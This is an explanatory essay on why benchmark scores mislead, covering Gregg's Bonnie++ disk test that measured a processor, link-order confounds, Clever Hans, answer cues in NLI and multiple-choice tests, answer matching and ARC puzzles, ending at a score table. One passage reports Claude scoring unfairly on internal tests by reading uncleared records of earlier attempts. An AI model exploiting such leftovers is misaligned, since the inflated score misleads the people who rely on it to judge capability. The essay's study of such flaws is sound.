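# Why benchmark scores can mislead: limiting factors, confounds and what a performance test measures

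## What a benchmark score is, and what can limit it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare systems. Engineers have run benchmarks on processors, disks and databases for decades, and AI developers now publish scores with almost every new model. For an AI model, the tasks may be exam questions, picture puzzles or software bugs to fix, and the score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. Most readers treat the score as a measure of how capable the system is, so they conclude that a disk with twice the score is twice as fast, or that a model scoring 40% on a reasoning test reasons badly.

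Sometimes that reading is correct. But every test also has a time limit, software that delivers the tasks and a way of marking the answers, and any of these can determine the score instead. This is easiest to see in computer performance testing, because an engineer can inspect each part of the machine while the test is running.

### A disk test that measured a processor

In *Active Benchmarking*, the performance engineer Brendan Gregg imagines a customer who is choosing an operating system for rented cloud machines and wants the one with faster disk access. He compared two candidates, SmartOS and Fedora Linux, using Bonnie++, a widely used free program advertised on its homepage as performing "simple tests of hard drive and file system performance". In the first test, which writes a file "per character", SmartOS reached 162,464 kilobytes a second and Fedora reached 52,384. SmartOS looks 3.1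 times as fast, and many people would end the comparison there.

Gregg instead watched the machine with other tools during the test. He began with the SmartOS disk, which did nothing for a few seconds and then wrote at well below the rate that Bonnie++ printed. This is normal, because an operating system holds newly written data in memory and copies it to the disk later. A program can therefore "write" a file faster than any disk could store it. Bonnie++ was timing the file system, the layer of software that organises files, and was testing the disk only indirectly.

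The program also passed about 128 kilobytes to the file system in each write, rather than a single character. Gregg traced this to putc(), the standard C routine that Bonnie++ calls once per character. It stores each character in a buffer in the program's own memory and sends the buffer on only when it is full. The buffer held 128 kilobytes on SmartOS and 4 on Fedora, so the two systems were not doing the same work. When Gregg edited the source code to give Fedora the larger buffer, its result rose by 18%. The buffer size therefore affected the result, but far too little to explain the 3.1-fold gap.

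Then he checked where the time went on SmartOS. Bonnie++ ran as a single thread, which kept one processor core busy 100% of the time and spent about 85% of that time running Bonnie++'s own code. A thread waiting for a disk would not have been using the core. The score therefore depended on how fast one core could fill a buffer a character at a time, and Gregg concluded that "it's basically a CPU test". He also tried the original Bonnie, an older program by Tim Bray that does the same work but is written in C instead of C++. On the same machine, its result was consistently 10% higher.

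Gregg admits that he had not explained the whole gap. On Fedora, Bonnie++ showed processor use of only 23%, so something other than a saturated core was probably limiting that run. He thought he might need a few more days of studying the operating systems and the virtualisation software to find out what it was.

Russell Coker, who wrote Bonnie++, explains in its documentation that the per-character test uses putc() and that part of the processor time it takes is spent in the C library. This overhead has affected results more as disks have sped up. Bray (2024) reports in *Remembering Bonnie* that he reran his old program on a laptop and got 56.9 megabytes a second when writing by character, with the processor at 99%, and 3,719 megabytes a second when writing in blocks, about 65 times as fast on the same disk.

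In *Active Benchmarking*, Gregg sums up how a benchmark can mislead: "you benchmark A, but actually measure B, and conclude you've measured C". In his example, A is the disk, B is a processor core running putc(), and C would have been a judgement about which operating system handles disks better. He calls it passive benchmarking when someone starts a test, leaves it alone and collects the number. In active benchmarking, the tester analyses every component while the test runs to find the one that determines the result. To check whether someone has done this, Gregg asks why the result was X and not 2X. An engineer who had analysed the test could answer that the program used one core and that core was fully busy, which a bar chart of the results wouldn't show.

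The question is useful even when a test exercises the right component. *Processor Benchmarking* (Gregg, 2021) describes a new processor that scored 2.6 times as fast as Intel's on a popular processor benchmark. Gregg was working for Netflix, which was deciding what to run its cloud on. Profiling showed that 85% of the processor's cycles went on a single instruction, integer division, and the new processor had a faster divider. The benchmark had mainly measured the divider, a small part of the processor, so a customer whose programs seldom divide would have seen little of that speedup.

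### The parts of an AI test, and some terms

Testing a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, takes more supporting software than testing a disk. This software, called the harness, presents the tasks and manages the model's tools and memory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes two kinds of harness. An evaluation harness hands out tasks, records the attempts and adds up the results. An agent harness, often called a scaffold, lets the model act, for instance by running the commands it writes and feeding the output back. The guide adds that a test of an agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task over many steps, evaluates the model and its harness together.

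A grader, which may be an answer key, a set of automatic tests or a second model, determines whether an attempt counts as a success. The score also depends on how the grader's results are combined. An agent that succeeds on three attempts out of four scores 75% when it gets one attempt per task. If all of three attempts must succeed, Anthropic's engineers calculate that it scores about 42%. If one success in three attempts is enough, it scores 98%. All three scores are correct, but a reader who sees only one will get a partial impression of the agent.

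A system's capability is what it can do under stated conditions, as opposed to what it scored on one occasion. The limiting factor, or bottleneck, is the part of a test that would raise the score most if it were improved. In the SmartOS run it was the processor core. A confound is something that varies along with the thing being compared and could explain the difference in scores, as buffer size did between SmartOS and Fedora. An artefact is a feature of a score that comes from how the test was made or run rather than from the capability it is meant to measure. The 10% difference between Bonnie and Bonnie++ is an artefact if the question is about disks.

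Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the abstract quality it is said to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint advice to testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, introduces it near the start. The advice comes from ten governments and similar bodies, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The Network recommends that testers define what they want to measure before they run anything and, if it has several components, measure these separately so that one skill does not confound another. The Network also warns that automatic marking draws testers towards whatever a machine can easily mark, which may be a stand-in for what they want to measure.

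None of this makes a limit a fault in itself. Somebody whose own software writes files through putc() has every reason to care about the Bonnie++ result. *Benchmarking and theories of performance*, a newsletter essay, has a good example of the difference. *Benchmarking and theories of performance* imagines an engineer who wants to know whether the database MySQL can carry a certain load, and who tests it without creating any indexes, the lookup tables that let a database find a record quickly. The results are dreadful. They are also a true answer to the question of how MySQL performs when somebody uses it badly, which is not what the engineer wanted to know. (It could be what a manager wants to know, if the staff are going to use it badly.)

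### Two simple models of a limit

Suppose data passes through a chain of machines that all work at once, each handing its output to the next. If the stages can process $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n$ units a second, then over a long run the chain delivers

$$T = \min(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n).$$

Suppose a program can produce 160 megabytes a second, the file system can accept 1,000 and the disk can store 400. Together they deliver 160. A disk ten times as fast would not change that. A program twice as fast would raise it to 320, but one three times as fast would raise it only to 400, the disk's limit. This is the reasoning behind Gregg's question, since explaining why the result was not double requires knowing which stage is slowest.

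InformIT's *Benchmarking Enterprise and Cloud Systems Performance*, a chapter from Gregg's book, describes a test from 1981. Bill Joy, who was writing the networking code for a version of Unix, sent four megabytes from one computer to another in 28 seconds. He noted that the sender's processor was saturated while the receiver's was idle about 30% of the time, so a faster receiver would not have sped up the transfer.

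The minimum rule applies only when the stages overlap. When they run one after another, their times add up, and improving any of them helps a little. Fedora's larger buffer fits this pattern. It replaced 32 small writes with one large one, and the time per kilobyte fell by about 15%, which suggests that the overhead of the small writes had taken up roughly that share of the run.

AI tests mostly call for a different model, since a model typically has to get several things right in order to get any credit. Consider a puzzle that comes as a picture. The system must read the picture correctly, reason its way to the answer and write the answer in the format the grader accepts. If the steps succeed or fail independently, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, then the chance of success is their product:

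$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

Put perception at 0.5, reasoning at 0.9 and correct format at 0.95. The expected score is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.43. On a benchmark with "reasoning" in its title, 43% looks like the score of a poor reasoner, and yet this system reasons correctly nine times in ten. Now improve one step at a time:

| Change | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.43 |
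| Perfect format | 0.45 |
| Perfect reasoning | 0.475 |
| Perfect perception | 0.855 |

Raising a step's success rate from $p$ to 1 multiplies the score by $1/p$, so perfecting the weakest step raises the score most. Here the factor is 2 for perception and 1.11 for reasoning. While perception stays at 0.5, no improvement in reasoning can raise the score above 0.5.

The model also shows how a comparison goes wrong. If a second system has 0.9 for perception, only 0.6 for reasoning and the same 0.95 for format, it scores 0.51 and beats the first. Anyone who reads the benchmark as a test of reasoning will then rank the two in the wrong order, because perception confounds the comparison.

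The product assumes that the skills fail independently, which is often doubtful. A cluttered picture may be both hard to read and hard to reason about, so that both failures occur on the same puzzles. If the failures overlap completely, the score rises to 0.5, the lowest of the three probabilities, as the minimum rule predicts. If they never overlap, the losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 add up and the score drops to 0.35. The same three skills can therefore yield anything from 35% to 50%, depending on how much their failures overlap, which is one reason to treat the product as at most a guide.

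The bigger difficulty is that nobody can recover the separate factors from their product. A score of 0.43 fits poor perception with good reasoning as well as it fits the reverse. Telling the two apart requires an ablation, which means rerunning the test with one component removed, replaced or fixed. For example, testers could give the system an accurate written description of the picture. If the score then rises to 0.85, perception was the bottleneck, and if it barely changes, the problem is elsewhere.

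### How link order reversed a comparison

Anybody might suspect the hidden factors in the examples so far, such as a buffer, or eyesight in a picture test. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) found confounds that few engineers would have thought to write down.

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. The study tested whether the popular compiler gcc produces faster programs at its O3 setting than at O2, which optimizes less for speed. The researchers timed twelve standard test programs under both settings, on machines running little else, with several runs per measurement.

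The compiler translates each file of a large program separately, and the linker then joins the pieces in whatever order they are listed. That order changes where the pieces sit in memory, but not what the program computes. Mytkowicz and colleagues built one of their programs, perlbench, in 33 link orders: the default, the alphabetical and 31 random ones. For each order they ran the O2 and O3 versions five times and calculated 95% confidence intervals. Depending on the order, O3 appeared to slow the program down by 7% or speed it up by 8%. On one of their machines, an Intel Core 2, O3 could appear either faster or slower than O2 for five of the twelve programs, depending on the link order.

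A second irrelevant factor, the size of the Unix environment, affected the results in a similar way. The environment is a block of text settings that Unix systems load into memory ahead of a program's working data. By padding it with text that the program never used, the researchers could make O3 look 12% slower or 9% faster on another of the twelve. The environment typically includes the user's name, so *How Not to Measure Computer System Performance* (2014) concludes that a student and his adviser could get different results from the same files on the same machine because one has a longer username.

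The mechanism is partly clear. Processors keep recently used instructions and data in small, fast memories, and how well these work depends on the addresses of the instructions and data. In a simulated processor, where the researchers could inspect everything, one program's speed depended on whether a short, frequently repeated loop fitted into a single slot of such a memory. They suspected a similar feature on the real Intel chip but could not confirm it because Intel had not published the details. They found clearer evidence for how the environment affects speed. In an ablation, they forced the working data to start at the same address every time, and the effect disappeared for every program except perlbench, which also copies the environment into another region of memory.

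The swings from link order and environment matter beyond the choice of compiler settings because they are about as large as the speed-ups that research papers typically report. Mytkowicz and colleagues went through 133 papers from four leading conferences and found 88 with a substantial experimental part. The median speed-up in these papers was 10%, and none of them dealt with the problem adequately. Most used about ten test programs in the hope that the biases would cancel. The biases did not fully cancel in the researchers' own tests, where the average speed-up across twelve programs still varied by 7% over 66 memory layouts.

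### Why repeated runs and narrow error bars do not help

People usually deal with an unreliable measurement by repeating it and reporting the average with an error bar. Mytkowicz and colleagues did this and got tight intervals, but one was around a 7% slowdown and another around an 8% speed-up, so they cannot both describe the effect of O3.

A line of algebra shows what went wrong. Write the result of run $i$ as

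$$y_i = \theta + b + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\theta$ is the quantity one wants, $b$ is a bias that the set-up adds to every run, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise that differs from run to run and averages out to zero. The mean of $n$ runs closes in on $\theta + b$, and its error bar shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Four times the runs give half the error bar. The bias $b$ stays exactly where it was, and nothing in the error bar gives away its size.

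With 10,000 picture puzzles, a true success rate of 0.43 would have a 95% interval of about one percentage point either way. A reader could be very sure of the 43% and still be badly wrong about the success rate for reasoning, which was 0.9.

InformIT's chapter describes an extreme case in which a firewall blocked every request a team sent to the web server they were testing, so the server did nothing. The team measured an average response time of more than a second, too slow for their needs, but this was how long the test program waited before giving up. Since such programs generally wait for a set period, repeating the test a hundred times would have produced very consistent results.

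Gregg goes further and argues that statistics can make matters worse, because a sound method makes a false result more credible. He would like statistics to expose bad benchmarks, but finds that they do so less often than he would like, because people frequently test the wrong target and get numbers that are statistically fine. He advises finding out what the test measures before doing the statistics. Error bars are still necessary, because without them a reader cannot tell whether a small difference between two models is due to luck. NIST, the American standards institute, has worked on better ones, using results from 22 language models on three well-known benchmarks. Error bars estimate how much a score would change if somebody repeated the test under the same conditions, but not whether those conditions were the right ones.

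Repeating the experiment with different set-ups does help. Mytkowicz and colleagues timed perlbench in 484 combinations of link order and environment size. Across all of them, O3 gave a speed-up of 0.7%, plus or minus 0.3, which is far smaller than the swings between individual set-ups. Curtsinger and Berger (2013), in *STABILIZER*, point out that one build of a program is one sample, however many times it runs. They wrote a tool that keeps reshuffling a program's layout in memory while it runs. When they tried it on a different compiler, LLVM, they could not distinguish the benefit of O3 over O2 from random noise.

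Shuffling, though, averages out only the factors that somebody thought to shuffle. It also doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing in every arrangement, such as Bonnie++, which would measure putc() in any link order.

### Scores that are too low and scores that are too high

A score can mislead in either direction, as the Bonnie programs show. The per-character test gives a figure far below what the disk can do, while the random-access test, which measures how many times a second the program can jump to a new place in a file, can give one far above it. The Bonnie++ documentation reports that an IBM machine with 64 megabytes of memory achieved 3,722 jumps a second on a 50-megabyte file. The whole file fitted in memory, so the test barely used the disk. On disks of the time, the rate fell towards 30 a second once memory could no longer help. Bray's remedy is to make the test file much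 larger than the memory. On his 2023 laptop, which has 32 gigabytes of memory, that meant a 64-gigabyte file and a wait of 35 minutes.

A score is too low when something other than a lack of the tested capability caused the system to fail. Anthropic's engineers report that their model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. One of their researchers found a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", along with vague instructions and tasks with a random element that made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Because both changed between the two scores, we can't tell from that account how much each contributed to the 53-point gain.

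A score is too high when the system can succeed without the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. Engineers at Anthropic saw this on some internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of earlier attempts, which nobody had cleared away. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, also inflates scores, because the model can recall what it was supposed to work out. Companies sometimes tailor a product to the test. In 1993 a consulting firm, the Standish Group, accused the database company Oracle of adding an option to its software purely to raise its result on a standard benchmark, TPC-A. Oracle rejected the charge and pointed out, correctly, that it had followed the letter of the specification. The council that ran the benchmark then banned such "benchmark specials" in its rules.

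Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in one test. If a grader marks a hundred answers, rejecting ten correct ones and accepting ten wrong ones, the total score is still right, but the same grader may give the wrong total for a system that makes different mistakes.

I suspect that scores that are too low are noticed sooner than scores that are too high, though none of the sources here provide counts. A developer whose model scores 42% has a strong reason to examine each failure, while one whose model scores 95% has much less reason to examine the successes. Developers can test whether a score is too low by removing the suspected obstacle and seeing whether the score rises. To test whether it is too high, they can remove something the task should require, such as the picture or even the question, and see whether the score falls.

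## Tests that can be passed without reading the question

In 1904 a horse named Hans was famous across Germany for doing sums. His owner, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, asked questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people, including a vet and a circus manager, watched him and found no trick. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he then varied only whether the questioner knew the answer.

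To test whether the horse Hans could add, von Osten whispered a number in his ear and Pfungst whispered another. Neither man heard the other's number, so only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 right. When the men repeated each problem after both knew the answer, he got 29 of 31.

Hans was watching the questioner, who bent forward slightly after asking and gave a tiny upward jerk of the head when Hans reached the right number of taps. Hans stopped when he saw the jerk. He answered 2 of 35 questions (6%) correctly when large blinders hid the questioner, compared with 50 of 56 (89%) when he could see the questioner. Von Osten did not know that he was giving a signal.

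Test questions can unintentionally give away their answers. A partial-input baseline is the score a system still gets when part of each item is missing.

### How the item writers gave the answers away

SNLI, a benchmark from 2015, tests whether a model can tell what follows from a sentence. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the model has to say whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). The question makes no sense without the premise, but in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of the test items correctly. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a successor with more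 varied texts, the classifier scored 52% to 54%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

The cues came from the crowd workers who wrote the items. They were given a premise and had to write one hypothesis of each type, and they fell into habits. For a hypothesis that must be true, they made the premise more general, replacing "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For a false one, they used words like "nobody" or said the people in the scene were asleep. For one that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose, which made neutral hypotheses longer. The instructions probably encouraged these habits. Their example gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment for a premise about two dogs running through a field, and "outdoors" and "animal" were among the five words most strongly tied to that label.

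None of this makes any single item wrong, so a reviewer who checks the items one at a time won't find the problem. Deleting the giveaway items doesn't work well either. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, "no" becomes a sign that the answer is one of the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues thought balancing the cues across the labels might be better.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, used a test they could balance. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the model must pick the statement, called a warrant, that links them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The two candidate warrants are that other search engines don't redirect to Google and that all other search engines do. BERT, then a new language model from Google,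 had a median score of 71% over 20 runs. Its best run scored 77%, three points below untrained people.

Trained on the warrants alone, with no claim and no reason, BERT still reached 71% in its best run. The strongest single cue was the word "not". In 64% of all items only one of the two warrants contained it, and that warrant was right 61% of the time. Somebody who followed this cue where it applied, and tossed a coin elsewhere, would expect to score

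$$0.64 \times 0.61 + 0.36 \times 0.5 \approx 0.57.$$

So "not" can't explain 71% by itself, especially since it was right only 52% of the time on the test set. BERT was presumably combining it with many weaker cues, and Niven and Kao found several, including "is", "do" and "are".

Negating an item's claim makes the wrong warrant the right one. As a control, they added a copy of every item with the claim negated. Each warrant was then right once and wrong once, so no word in it could indicate whether it was the right answer. BERT, trained on the original items and now given the whole argument, scored 53% in its best run and 50% on average.

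Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments, which seems fair for the BERT they trained. It is less clear what BERT could have learned from better training items, because a footnote mentions that it scored above chance when also trained on the negated copies. They attributed this to further cues connecting claims with warrants.

### Answering from the options alone

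These results are old and come from models far weaker than today's, tested on items that crowd workers wrote in a hurry. Exam questions written by experts might be harder to answer without reading the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested this by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to choose the right answer from the options alone. If a benchmark had separate training items, they used those. Otherwise, they trained the model on half of the test and scored it on the other half.

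| Benchmark | Chance | Score from options alone | Corrected for lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (college subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about pictures) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag (how a scene continues) | 25% | 93% | 91% |

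The last column makes the rows comparable. Suppose the model works out a share $s$ of the items from their options and guesses the rest, with chance $c$ of being right. Its accuracy is then $a = s + (1-s)c$, which gives

$$s = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}.$$

For MMLU that is 0.14/0.75, or about 19%. For MMMU-Pro it is 46%, and there the model had neither the question nor the picture.

MMLU-Pro's developers tried to make MMLU harder by using GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, raising the number per question from four to ten. The score expected from guessing fell from 25% to 10%, but the score from options alone rose slightly. Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong answers written by a language model are easier to tell apart from right ones. TruthfulQA was also revised after people noticed that picking the odd one out of four options worked well. The second version has only two options, but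 the trained model scored 83% on it without seeing the questions.

Models can do some of this without special training. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the answer options from three benchmarks, and all twelve models scored well above chance. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles), GPT-5 got 55.7%, while guessing gives about 25%.

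### Answering picture questions without the picture

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 the questions from six visual benchmarks. They left out the images and didn't tell the models that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. Individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

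Researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-rays, without any X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. This score clearly doesn't show that the model reads X-rays better than a radiologist, but people usually draw that conclusion from a score like this when a model does have the images.

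The 70% to 80% needs some care, though, because it is a ratio of two accuracies that both include lucky guesses. On a four-option test, a model that scores 50% with the picture and guesses at random without it, scoring about 25%, has a ratio of 50% even though it got nothing from the text.

With the images removed, GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told there was no image and asked for its best guess than when the prompt didn't mention that the image was missing and it answered as if the image were there. Test developers commonly use the first kind of prompt to find questions that can be answered without the image, so they will miss some.

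Not every picture test is this weak. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that seeing the image raised models' accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points across ten domains. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. That number is hard to interpret because a lucky guess by any of the five counts. Five people guessing independently on four-option questions would produce at least one right answer 76% of the time. The range across domains is more informative. Because it is so wide, each benchmark needs its own test without images before anyone can say how much its scores depend on seeing them.

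### Whether a model that has the question uses the shortcut

A partial-input baseline often tests a different model from the one being evaluated, whereas Pfungst put the blinders on Hans himself. Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the answer options alone, and its success shows that the options contain usable cues. A model that also has the question may be able to answer without those cues, and Chandak and colleagues say that it won't necessarily exploit them.

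One small model scored 39% on MMLU from the answer options alone. If that were the most any system could score this way, at least 51 points of a 90% score would depend on reading the question. But a better model might score higher from the options, which would lower that minimum.

Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI in two to study the models' behaviour, calling items "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled them correctly and "hard" if it had not. The best of three leading models, given both sentences, scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones, and the researchers took the gap to mean that such models rely heavily on cues. The gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a model that followed exactly the same cues as the classifier would have scored zero on the hard items, where those cues mislead. The score of 72.7% therefore suggests that the model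 made considerable use of the premise. Some of the easy items may also be easy for legitimate reasons, since, as the researchers point out, a dog really is an animal.

A better test alters the input and checks how the same model responds. According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Srikanth and Rudinger used altered items to check whether models that receive both sentences ignore the premise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the idea to models that read the record of an AI agent's failed attempt and say where the mistake was. Its test moves a cue to another place in the record and leaves the mistake where it was, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue. Niven and Kao's balanced test set has the same advantage, which is why their result is better evidence about BERT than the 71% from warrants alone.

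In tests with images, a model's explanation doesn't establish whether it used the image. Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between a model's descriptions of real images and its descriptions of images it had never received. *Mirage Probes* (2026) likewise treats reliance on the text as unobservable in a single answer, and estimates it by comparing the model's responses with and without the image. That comparison is only a proxy, because a model may give the same answer both times for different reasons.

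There is at least a plausible account of why a model might learn to ignore the picture. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the right answers. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* compares the best possible model, which predicts answer $a$ from question $q$ and image $v$, with the best model that uses the question alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = \beta(D).$$

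With the usual loss, the gap $\beta(D)$ is the average information that the images in dataset $D$ add about the answers once the questions are known. If the answers are mostly predictable from the questions alone, the gap is close to zero, and training hardly penalises a model for ignoring the images.

### Could the model be guessing the question?

Inferring the question from the answer options is a less shallow shortcut than spotting a telltale word. For example, a good student who saw the options "mitosis", "meiosis", "osmosis" and "photosynthesis" could make a decent guess at what the examiner was asking. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, looked for this in four open models. Given only the options, the models beat the baseline of always choosing the most common answer in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

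The researchers first checked for contamination. They supplied the question but replaced all four options with the correct answer, or left them blank, so that a model could do well only by remembering the letter of the correct option. The models barely beat the baseline. The researchers then asked each model to write a question that would fit the options and then answer it. On two of the three benchmarks, the models scored about as well this way as they had with the options alone. The researchers also examined 43 ARC items on which Meta's Llama 2 had written an answerable question and chosen the right option. Its question had the same meaning as the original in 42% of those items, but never did when it chose a wrong option.

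Guessing the question is therefore part of the explanation. It can't be all of it, because the items that a model got right by this route only partly overlapped with the ones it got right from the options directly. (The agreement averaged 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

Balepur and colleagues (2025) read the reasoning that newer models write before answering without the question. Some of it was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked the messiest of the numbers. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled some out or guessed at the question. When models guessed at the question on ARC, their guess matched the original 83% of the time if they got the item right and 9% if they got it wrong. The researchers therefore argue that success without the question is not always a flaw in the test.

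The researchers have a point, since a model that reconstructs a science question and answers it does know some science. But the evidence that models do this is weak. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, and they can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions, even though no guess matched an original word for word. Even if models do reconstruct the questions, skill at guessing what an examiner asked still confounds a score meant to measure knowledge of chemistry.

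In either case, reading the reasoning can help find items worth repairing. One ARC question asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini chose the glass bottle.

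### Why a low baseline doesn't clear a test

A developer who finds that nothing beats chance on partial input may be tempted to declare the test sound. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed a counterexample. They put one code word in each SNLI premise (A, C or E) and one in each hypothesis (B, D or F), and let the pair determine the label:

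| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and column, so neither code word alone predicts the label. A model given both sentences can score 100% by memorising the nine entries and ignoring the English.

The effect is milder in the real SNLI. A version of BERT that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. When Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the premise, the score rose to 74.6%, so that one word solved 15% of the items the first version had missed. In one item, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added word was "camera". The word helped because people in the training items tend to smile at cameras, so a crying child usually contradicts the premise.

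A baseline can also be low because the model used to measure it is weak. GoldenSwag is a filtered version of an older benchmark, HellaSwag, that keeps items models found harder to answer from the options alone. A model that is only prompted with the options does score lower on GoldenSwag. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model to answer from the options, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and only 87% on HellaSwag.

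A model can also seem to rely on cues when the items are too difficult for it. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a benchmark of the same type as SNLI. In its two later rounds, a model given both sentences did hardly better than one given only the hypothesis. On SNLI, a gap that small would have suggested that the model relied on cues. Here both scores were poor, and the paper concluded that the items were too difficult for the model.

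### Letting the model write its own answer

If a test's multiple-choice options give away the answer, one remedy is to remove them. In what Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, the model under test is given only the question and writes its own answer. A second model, the matcher, then checks whether that answer means the same thing as the correct one.

They checked the method on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics, because software can verify the answers there. Agreement with the software is reported as Scott's $\pi$,

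$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the share of answers on which two graders agree and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97, while marking the same model on a multiple-choice version of the problems gave 0.26. Most of the disagreements were problems that the model got right with options and wrong without them. Asking it to judge each option separately gave about 50% accuracy, close to the matcher's 52%, but $\pi$ was only 0.43. The total was nearly right and many of the individual marks were wrong.

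Simple software can't check answers written in words, so people graded the models' answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, by hand. Matchers, which are language models that compare an answer with the reference answer, agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Without the answer options, scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20%, to 60% for the best models tested, and some models changed places in the rankings.

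Shortcuts account for only part of the drop. Models often work out an answer first and try again if it isn't among the options, so the options also help them catch mistakes. A person with a real question would not provide that help, so for many purposes the lower score is more useful.

Free-form answers create their own grading problems, because the grader needs to see the correct answer. DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, reached a $\pi$ of 0.98 on MATH as a matcher, comparing answers with the key, but only 0.72 when it judged them without the key. On the science questions, most errors by models judging without the key were wrong answers that they accepted. Any mistake in the key also leads to mistakes in a matcher's grades. A model that has memorised an answer can write it out as easily as pick it, so removing the options doesn't solve contamination, which has also affected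 coding tests.

Many questions don't work without answer options. "Which of the following is true?" makes no sense without them, and other questions have several good answers. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions, and the rest leaned towards science and mathematics. Translations, summaries and proofs have no single correct answer to match against. The researchers also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, for instance by giving a vague answer or several at once. Until someone does, they suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with the matcher.

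## Picture puzzles meant to test reasoning but limited by vision

A model that can answer questions about a picture without looking at it scores too high. Pictures can also lower a score. On some visual puzzles that researchers use to test reasoning, the models that failed had often misread the picture before they started reasoning about it.

The best known of these puzzles come from ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with the same hidden rule turning the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and produce the result cell by cell. In one puzzle, a green shape sits in the upper left and a small block in the lower right, and the position of the block's one yellow cell shows how far to turn the green shape. Chollet wanted to measure fluid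 intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so nobody could have learned the rules at school.

People find these puzzles fairly easy. AI models did badly on them for years, and many researchers took this as evidence that the models reasoned badly. The gap has since largely closed. In December 2025 ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the benchmark, reported that the best commercial model it had verified on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC, scored 37.6%. The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model in September 2026, gives these scores:

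| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (the original ARC) | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 97.5% | 90.0% |
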